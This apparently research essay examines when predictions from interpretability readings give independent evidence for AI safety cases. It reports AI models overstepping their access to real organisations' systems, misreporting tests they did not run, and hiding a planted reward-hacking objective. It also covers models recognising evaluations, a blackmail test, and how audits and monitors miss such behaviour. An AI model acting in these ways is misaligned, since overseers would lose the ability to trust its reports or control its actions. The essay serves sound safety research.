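What an AI assistant has already read could also make its prediction a poor test of a label. Suppose an assistant that has read about emergent misalignment labels a feature "toxic persona" and predicts that a model with this feature will misbehave broadly. The prediction could come entirely from the assistant's reading, even if nobody showed it the new model's behaviour. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for predictions that differ from anything in the published work, such as which of two similar models will misbehave.

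### Beating the black-box baseline

Write R for "the reading is reliable" and S for "the prediction succeeds". By Bayes' rule,

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / [P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R)].

Suppose the engineer gives her reading a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and a reliable reading would make a successful prediction 80% of the time. If the prediction had a 50% chance of success even with an unreliable reading, its success raises her belief to

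0.16 / (0.16 + 0.40) ≈ 0.29.

If it had only a 5% chance, the same success raises her belief to

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80.

The model did the same thing in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how likely the prediction was to succeed even if the engineer's reading was unreliable. That chance has to be below 20% for her to conclude that her reading is probably reliable.

Nobody can look this number up. The obvious substitute is a forecast by someone who has seen only inputs and outputs, but it can be too low. The engineer has read the delivery conversations and knows how companies train their models. She may have picked late refunds partly because they seemed likely, even if she believes she got the idea from the deadline feature. Her prediction would then have a better chance of coming true than an outsider's forecast suggests. The number is even harder to estimate once the result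 is known, because sceptics and supporters can each judge how predictable it was in the way that suits them.

Both problems are smaller if the engineer collects rival forecasts before running the test. She could give the delivery conversations to several support managers and a capable language model, and ask them how likely each of 30 behaviours is. Late refunds would be one of the 30, so the question would not give away her prediction. She could also ask colleagues who know the model as well as she does but haven't seen the reading. If the best of these forecasters gives late refunds a 50% chance, her success is only weak evidence for the reading, even if the result surprised her.

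Another difficulty is that the best black-box forecast keeps improving. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes two findings made without looking inside a model. Sui, Duede and colleagues found that hallucinated answers are measurably more like stories than other answers, so an unusually story-like answer deserves extra checking. Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, then observed related choices, such as whether the models picked disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about a subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

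Suppose an engineer had predicted from a model's activations, before anyone published such results, that its opinions would drift during a long debate. The prediction would seem ordinary today, but its success would still be good evidence for her reading of the activations if she could not have known what later researchers found. A better baseline today would weaken the case for using her reading, because a method that takes less work might now give the same forecasts. A reading's reliability should therefore be judged against a baseline from the time of the prediction, and the need for it against a current one.

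### Who checks the judge?

Researchers often use a second language model to judge behaviour. If they use the same judge to find a feature and to test predictions based on it, the judge's mistakes can make a wrong prediction look correct. Suppose the judge marks sarcastic answers as malicious. Researchers who use its marks to search for a malice feature will find one that represents sarcasm. When they see this feature active in a new model, they predict that the model will give malicious answers. The model gives sarcastic answers, the judge marks them as malicious, and the researchers count the prediction as correct.

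This is why the third premise requires a different measure. But the researchers would still need a way to know that the second measure was any better. The sociologist Harry Collins raised this problem for science in general and called it the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises it as a circle in which scientists recognise a correct result because it comes from a good instrument, and recognise a good instrument because it gives correct results.

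Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, faint disturbances in gravity caused by accelerating masses. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, describes how the physicist Joseph Weber tried to detect them in the 1960s. Weber hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, shielded it from ordinary vibrations, and attached crystals that turned any remaining vibration into an electrical signal. In 1969 he reported about seven peaks a day in this signal. Other physicists were sceptical, partly because waves that strong would have meant the universe was losing energy far too quickly.

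Six other experiments failed to find the waves Weber had reported. Collins argues that this did not settle the matter, because nobody could tell whether Weber's detector or the other six were faulty without already knowing whether the waves existed. Weber criticised all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them. The scientists Collins interviewed cited the experimenter's personality, the university's prestige and even nationality among their reasons for trusting or distrusting a result. He concluded that they had no scientific criteria for deciding the question. Feiten objects that scientists may use unscientific reasons even when scientific ones are available.

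Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that there were good scientific reasons to side with Weber's critics. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber suggested that they had missed gravitational waves because they used a different method of analysis, so they applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, while Weber's method failed to detect such pulses. Weber had also made a programming error that produced false matches between his two detectors, and he once reported matches in data recorded four hours apart.

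Collins accepted that the test pulses had helped to end the dispute but denied that they had to do so. A test pulse stands in for the real signal, and the test works only if the two affect the detector in the same way. One researcher doubted that they did, because an electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. He tried to calibrate his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins argues on his Cardiff University page that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the electrical test.

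Franklin's evidence seems strong enough to have justified rejecting Weber's results. But Collins identified a real weakness in any calibration, since someone has to judge whether the test signal is similar enough to the real one. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins still disagree about how to study the episode and what the scientists intended, but no longer about deep principles of knowledge.

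The regress is more serious in some cases than in others. Collins also studied a physicist who had great trouble building a new kind of laser, although he had built similar ones before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* point out that everyone could tell when the laser worked, because it could vaporise concrete. Some predictions about language models have outcomes as plain as this, such as whether a newline appears or whether a refund leaves the company's account. The regress doesn't arise for these predictions because nobody has to judge whether they came true.

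A prediction that a model will deceive someone is closer to Weber's problem, since researchers disagree about which answers count as deception. They can calibrate a judge by training a model to deceive in a known way and checking whether the judge notices. But Collins's objection then applies, because deliberately trained deception may differ in kind from deception that arises by accident. Khan and colleagues face the same question about their artificial circuits, where HyVE chose the right type of role for up to 79% of the components. They also tested HyVE on a circuit that an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B, uses for addition, and the best version explained 8 of 10 components correctly. But nobody had designed that circuit, so they had no equally good answer key.

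The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), suggests what researchers can do when they have no agreed standard. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, scientists needed to know the true temperature at each point, but they could measure that only with a thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could do without knowing which type was right. A type that gives different readings at the same temperature can't always be correct. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well, even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

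Researchers could test an AI judge in the same way, by rewording its instructions or building it from a different model and checking whether it still gives the same verdicts. If small changes turn many "deceptive" verdicts into "honest" ones, the judge is not fit to score a prediction about deception. Passing this test would not prove the judge is right, just as agreement among air thermometers did not prove that air expands evenly. Several judges can share a mistake, especially if their developers trained them on similar text.

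Agreement between instruments is more convincing when they work differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this point about tiny dots that biologists saw in cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same pattern appeared in microscopes that work on quite different physical principles, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false image. For a claim about deception, an equivalent test might compare an AI judge's verdicts with records of what an agent did and with the verdicts of people who saw only those records.

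A measure doesn't have to be completely independent to be useful. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* argues that physicists at the collider cannot fully separate calibration from measurement but still avoid Collins's regress. The main requirement for an internal reading is that the mistakes that helped produce it don't also make its prediction look successful.

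### Counting the failures

Suppose the engineer made 20 predictions from her reading, each with a 5% chance of success if the reading was unreliable. She reports only that at least one succeeded. Treating the predictions as independent, an unreliable reading would produce at least one success with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

and a reliable one almost certainly would. A reader who started at 0.2 should therefore end at

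0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64) ≈ 0.28,

about the same as after one success that had an even chance anyway. If the reader learned that exactly one of the 20 had succeeded, the reading would be as good as refuted, since a reliable one should have produced about 16 successes.

A few hidden failures are enough to change the conclusion:

| What the reader knows | Belief that the reading is reliable |
|---|---|
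| No predictions yet | 0.20 |
| One success | 0.80 |
| One success and one failure | 0.46 |
| One success and two failures | 0.15 |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 0.28 |

Each success in the table had a 5% chance of occurring if the reading was unreliable. With two failures for each success, the engineer's tests should lower the reader's trust in the reading.

Weber's critics suspected him of a similar mistake. Franklin and Collins quote one critic as saying that Weber tried many definitions of a signal and many thresholds on the same data until a peak appeared, though the critic was repeating a widely held view and not something he had seen. Particle physicists faced the same general problem in the 1960s. They had been announcing new particles when a bump in a graph stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance in 0.27% of cases. Because they were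 plotting so many graphs, they raised the standard to four standard deviations, which happens by chance in 0.0064% of cases. In 1,000 places with nothing to find, the old rule would give two or three false discoveries on average, while the new one would give none about 94% of the time.

The harm from hiding failed predictions depends on whether the attempts all tested the same reading. Suppose 20 teams each study a different reading and make one prediction. With the same figures as before, four of the readings are reliable and produce about 3.2 successes, while the other 16 produce about 0.8. Even if the teams publish only their successes, about 80% of the published readings will be reliable, so hiding the failures does no direct harm in this case.

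Readers who see only published successes can't tell whether the share of readings that are reliable is closer to 1% or 20%. If it is 1%, a single success that had a 5% chance of happening even if the reading was unreliable raises the probability that the reading is reliable to only 14%. A researcher who draws candidates from thousands of features should usually assume a starting figure nearer 1%.

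It is not always clear what counts as a failure, either. If the model refuses the late refund, the engineer can say that the deadline feature pushed towards a refund but another feature outweighed it. This could be true, and scientists often have good reason to defend a theory in this way. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. Bamford argues that they were right not to blame the law, because they knew too little about the space beyond Uranus to assume it was empty. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in two evenings of routine work.

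The engineer can defend her reading in the same way, as long as she acknowledges the failure. She first claimed that the deadline feature would lead to a refund, and it didn't. She now claims that it does unless a second feature is active, but she built that claim to fit the refusal. Just as Le Verrier and Adams could say where to look, she should be able to make a new prediction, such as which late requests will activate the second feature and be refused.

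AI agents routinely make revisions like this. When an experiment refutes one of HyVE's hypotheses, the agent proposes another in light of the failure and tests it. This is a sensible way to do research, but a hypothesis that passes after three others have failed has weaker support than one that passes first. Khan and colleagues found that most of the agent's problems came at the testing stage, from incomplete plans, faulty code or hypotheses it could not resolve. An agent's log can, however, record every hypothesis it tried, including discarded ones that a human researcher might forget.

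### What the success is evidence for

A prediction can pass all these tests and still concern a different behaviour from the one in question. The engineer's success with refunds supports her account of how deadlines affect the model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would hide a mistake from her, even if some of the same features are involved.

Write C for the claim that the reading is reliable for the behaviour she cares about, and R for the claim that it is reliable for the behaviour she tested. If the success affects C only through R, then

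P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R).

Suppose the reading has a 50% chance of working for concealed mistakes (C) if it works for refunds (R), and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A success that raises P(R) from 0.2 to 0.8 then raises P(C) only from 0.18 to 0.42. If the two behaviours are unrelated, P(C | R) equals P(C | not R), and no success with refunds changes P(C).

The obvious remedy is to predict behaviour that closely resembles the behaviour at issue. This isn't always possible, because the most important behaviours may be rare or too dangerous to provoke. Knowing the mechanism could justify a higher value for P(C | R), but the success with refunds does not establish the mechanism.

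Friedman and Duede have a more general reason to doubt that success in one setting carries over to another. They argue that researchers cannot tell what kind of state they have found inside a model without observing how the model behaves in many settings. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence might accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide what someone says and be fairly consistent, so a probe that finds a "true" direction in a model's activations may not distinguish them. In a person, one can tell them apart by changing the evidence, which should affect belief, or the practical stakes, which affect acceptance.

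They draw on a similar argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who discuss weakly electric fish. These fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

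Even if internal readings always depend on some behaviour for their meaning, they can still provide separate evidence about other behaviour. A manufacturer can check a thermometer in ice water and boiling water, and a nurse can then use it to find out whether a patient has a fever. The nurse relies on those earlier checks but doesn't need to know the patient's temperature beforehand. Similarly, the deadline feature gets its label from delivery conversations, and the engineer can use it to predict refunds that nobody has seen.

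Friedman and Duede could accept most of this. They say research on mechanisms is worth pursuing, and deny only that it is the whole answer or even the largest part of it. They also recommend severe tests, and say that passing or failing one is informative about the setting where it took place. They consider such slow, piecemeal progress appropriate for a high-stakes technology.

The thermometer comparison is imperfect because ice water doesn't behave differently when someone measures it, while a language model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Suppose researchers label a feature using tests that the model recognises, then confirm a prediction with another test that it also recognises. The predicted behaviour is new, but the label could still be reliable throughout testing and fail in ordinary use. Researchers can avoid this particular problem by predicting behaviour in ordinary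 use and checking the prediction against records that the company would have kept anyway.

### Back to the honesty probe

The developer with the invented honesty probe could not tell whether it detected dishonesty or only whatever the graders react to.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it detects dishonesty. With the error rates from the original example, 5% if it does and 90% if it doesn't, the chance that the probe would pass a dishonest model that had fooled the graders is

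0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.73.

An honest model gets a good verdict 95% of the time, so a good verdict multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 0.95/0.73, or about 1.3. This raises the probability from 80% after the behavioural test to 84%.

Before relying on the probe, the developer tests it on an earlier version of the model that carries out programming tasks and reports on its own work. The graders never marked such reports. The probe flags many reports on database tasks, although people who read them find nothing wrong. The developer predicts that on new database tasks, this version will often claim to have passed tests that it did not run. Black-box forecasters give the prediction a 5% chance. The developer then checks the computer's log of which tests ran and finds that the prediction was correct.

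If this was the developer's only attempt, and a probe that detects dishonesty would have succeeded 80% of the time, the probability that this probe detects it rises to 0.8. The chance that the probe would pass a dishonest new model falls to

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22.

The same good verdict on the new model now multiplies the odds that it is honest by about 4.3, which raises the probability from 80% to about 95%. That is much more than 84%, but less than the 99% the developer would have claimed by treating the probe as fully independent. The calculation assumes that a probe which works on reports about database tasks also works on the new model's answers. If that is doubtful, the true figure lies between 84% and 95%.

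A successful prediction can therefore break the circle for a particular reading and a particular kind of behaviour, to the extent that the five premises hold. The probe's result then counts as partly separate evidence, because the developer has a reason to trust it that did not come from the graders. The developer still depends on accurate logs, on forecasters who were good enough to set a fair baseline, and on the new model resembling the old one.

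The reasoning can also become circular again. The developer now knows from the logs that the earlier version misreports its tests, so citing the probe as a second reason to believe this would count the same evidence twice. The probe is useful for reports that nobody has checked. If the developer retrains it on the database reports to improve its accuracy, those reports become part of its training data, and the retrained probe will need a new prediction to test it.

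## What a predicted behaviour adds to a safety case

Developers writing a safety case can draw on behavioural evidence from tests and ordinary use, and on internal evidence from the model's activations or weights. They can also use training evidence, such as what data went into the model and how earlier models turned out after similar training. A successful prediction strengthens the internal evidence, but how much it adds to the whole case depends on how these kinds of evidence combine.

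Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the training these models received each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines these four claims into "very unlikely", which is reasonable only if they can fail separately.

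Suppose a behavioural test misses one dangerous model in ten, an internal reading misses one in five, and a review of the training misses half. If each misses for its own reasons, the share of dangerous models that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%. But suppose 5% of dangerous models have some property that defeats every check, while the rest get past each check at the rates above. The share is then

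0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

Halving the reading's error rate would only reduce this to about 5.5%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness.

One possible shared weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If earlier models behaved better during tests, Anthropic's experience with them could be misleading in the same way as its assessment of the current ones. The company lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The combination needs a reading that doesn't just repeat the mistakes of the behavioural tests, and a successful prediction that meets the five premises gives some assurance of this.

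### Predicting that nothing will happen

The successful circuit predictions were about errors, such as missing newlines and unclosed brackets. Safety cases mostly need predictions that errors will not occur, which are much harder to turn into evidence.

Suppose 99% of models would behave well on a certain prompt. An engineer who gives her reading a 0.2 chance of being reliable uses it to predict that her model will behave well, and it does. Even if a reliable reading could never be wrong about this, her belief in it should rise only to

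0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.202.

Now suppose the reading implied that the model would misbehave on that prompt, and it did. If a reliable reading would succeed 80% of the time and an unreliable one 1% of the time, her belief rises to

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.95.

If the prompts were independent, she would need about 436 correct forecasts of good behaviour to learn as much as she did from this one forecast of bad behaviour. In practice she would need more, because a model that behaves well on one prompt will probably behave well on the next.

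A correct forecast of good behaviour is stronger evidence for an internal finding when other people expected bad behaviour. Suppose the model usually grants late refunds to customers who mention a deadline, but the engineer finds that court dates don't activate her deadline feature. She predicts that the model will refuse customers who mention a court date, and it does. Past outputs suggested that it would grant those refunds, so the refusals are good evidence for her reading of the feature. But she can run this test only because the model often misbehaves, and a developer is unlikely to want to release such a model.

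Developers may also want to argue from a reading's silence, for example that a model isn't deceiving anyone because no deception feature is active. This depends on how often the reading stays silent when the model is deceptive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the reading never gives a false alarm. If it detects 60% of such tendencies, its silence lowers the chance to

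0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

If the reading detects 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. One successful prediction shows that the reading can detect something, but not how much it misses. For instance, the toxic persona feature hardly rose in some copies of GPT-4o that scored as misaligned.

A search of Anthropic's own records had a similar weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

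The wider search is more convincing partly because it found all four known incidents again. But a search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. To measure a detection rate well, researchers need many cases with known answers.

### Models with planted tendencies

Researchers can create such cases by training a model to have a bad tendency and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

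The researchers gave their model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting errors in the scoring. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as penalising answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

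Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The game shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but not how much the internal readings contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. In later work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents could succeed at the same task with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that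 the autoencoder may mainly have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. If so, a safety case that treated the autoencoder's findings as separate from the training evidence would count much the same evidence twice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that doesn't need those documents. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other produces an approximation ĥ of the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The versions they evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

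This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. The resulting texts are readable but often wrong about details. For example, one text generated from a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers found that general themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, are more likely to be true.

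They then gave AI agents different sets of tools to audit a version of the planted model. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's text described this as a known reward-model bias.

There are some reasons for caution. The autoencoder began as a copy of the planted model, so it already contained knowledge of the fictional paper. It might have recognised the chocolate and supplied the explanation from that knowledge, even if the explanation wasn't in the activation. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from model internals, because they thought the earlier version undervalued it. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports that two of them had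 marked by hand, then finalised it before grading all the runs.

The results also depended on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed particular preferences but not the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor who had used only that layer could have taken the absence of that idea as evidence that there was no hidden objective.

The most important result for prediction is that the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It mainly helped them explain behaviours they had already seen. A better test of forecasting would ask agents to name the objective and then predict what the model will do on subjects they haven't tried. The five preferences left out of the second stage of training would be good subjects for this test. Marks and colleagues used them to check that the model had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate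 habits.

### How natural are the planted cases?

A planted tendency is useful only if a reading that detects it would also detect one that arose by accident. The reward-model objective was probably easier to detect in one respect, because the training documents described it in words. An accidental tendency may not match anything people have written about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that models may hold some information in a form they cannot express in language, which the researchers' tool could miss.

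The auditors also knew they were taking part in a game, so they had good reason to keep looking. A company auditing a model it hopes to release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A fairer test would mix models that have planted problems with ordinary ones and count the false alarms.

Emergent misalignment is a more natural test case, because the broad misbehaviour comes from how the model generalises, as an accidental tendency might. But the fine-tuning that causes it is still short and narrow compared with a commercial model's training.

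A single model with a planted tendency also provides little evidence about a detection rate, however many teams examine it. If auditors found the planted tendency in each of 59 different models, that would rule out a detection rate below 95% with about 95% confidence. The result would still apply only to tendencies like those the researchers thought to plant.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to investigate behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. On one prompt that mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's texts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

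This is a small but real test of behaviour. Someone who had seen only the prompt and reply could easily have attributed the reply to the vodka, whereas the internal reading implied that the reply didn't depend on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say whether they wrote down the expected result beforehand, and they describe the change of drink for only one prompt. But in five transcripts that each switched to a different language, the texts mentioned the right language early and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

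The readings suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected, and later found, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Their prediction was correct, but it was about the model's training rather than its behaviour, and someone who had seen only the English prompts and foreign answers might have suspected the same thing.

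In another case, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which also showed an earlier answer ending in 91 outweighing the tool's 92.

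Agreement between the two methods is useful because they can make different mistakes. But both were applied to the same model on the same prompt, so they could not show how often it would ignore a tool on other prompts. In both cases the auditors started with odd behaviour and looked inside the model for its cause. Apart from the change from vodka to champagne, neither investigation used an internal finding to predict unseen behaviour.

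### When the model recognises the test

A correct forecast of behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript it never mentioned suspecting a test. But the autoencoder's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

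Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check such readings directly, since nobody can observe what the model believes. Instead, they varied conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion that it is being tested. They compared tests with ordinary conversations, rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. The readings generally moved in the expected direction.

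To compare tests, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text reading for any of them referred to a test. Two ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. However, the measure can miss awareness even when the model expresses it openly. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

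These checks predicted changes in an internal reading, but a safety case needs evidence of how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) finds that the published system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Internal readings did connect the awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

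Anthropic could use those readings to predict which choices would change, and in what direction, if the same prompt were made more realistic. If awareness shaped a choice, a more realistic version should often change it. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions from people who had seen only the transcripts.

Recognising a test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks than it would if it knew the systems were real.

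The same uncertainty affects a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. A prediction of the improvement would have been correct either way, but only better training would be a reason to expect the same improvement outside tests.

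### After further training

Developers often keep training a model after testing it. Further training can change what activates a feature and how later layers respond to it, so an interpretation that predicted behaviour in one version may not predict it in the next.

Some evidence suggests that readings can survive such changes. Persona vectors from very early in the training of OLMo-3 7B could still steer the finished chatbot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. But the toxic persona feature stayed raised in OpenAI's retrained model after the misalignment had almost disappeared, so the same reading came with different behaviour.

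Even a small risk that training changes what a reading means adds up over many rounds. A reading with a 95% chance of keeping its meaning through each round has only about a 60% chance of keeping it through ten.

If a developer has trained a predicted behaviour away, testing a new prediction about a behaviour that remains would be more informative than repeating the old test on the new version. For example, if the model no longer grants late refunds, the deadline feature may have changed its meaning, or it may still make refunds more likely while something stronger outweighs it. The developer could fine-tune a copy to grant refunds again, but the test would then be on a model that has had further training.

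### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, and based that judgement partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. However, it considered several of the report's supporting claims weak. It also warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and that the alignment assessment had missed some misaligned behaviour.

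In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that argues for a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

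That last doubt is another case of the problem of absence. If Anthropic's methods would give reassuring results for a dangerous model almost as often as for a safe one, reassuring results should change a reader's mind very little. An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of this problem, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies. But evaluators still have to check that the model isn't hiding abilities, and the argument gets weaker as models improve. Developers will then depend more on evidence about what their models tend to do, including readings of their internals.

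Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

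### The record a developer would need

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies and outside investigators should publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. For a prediction based on an internal finding, that evidence would include how the developer arrived at the prediction.

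The engineer who studied late deliveries could keep a record like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact reading | The deadline feature, its layer, and the level that counts as active |
| The model | The version she studied, the version she tested, and any training in between |
| What shaped the reading | The 50 delivery conversations, the autoencoder's training data, other features she considered, and informal trials |
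| The prediction and what would refute it | At least 30 refunds in 100 late requests with a deadline, and at most 10 in 100 without one |
| Rival forecasts | Estimates from support managers who have not seen the reading |
| How she will score the result | Payments from the company's account |
| Other predictions from the same reading | All of them, including failures and tests she abandoned |
| Misses | Forbidden refunds that the model granted while the feature was inactive |
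| The claim it supports | How the model handles refunds, but not whether it would hide a mistake |

She would fill in everything before the test except the result, the misses and any later training, which she would add as they occur. To prove that she wrote the early entries before the test, she could deposit them with an outside evaluator, who could keep them private if they contained company secrets. The evaluator would also know if the developer later left a prediction out of its safety case.
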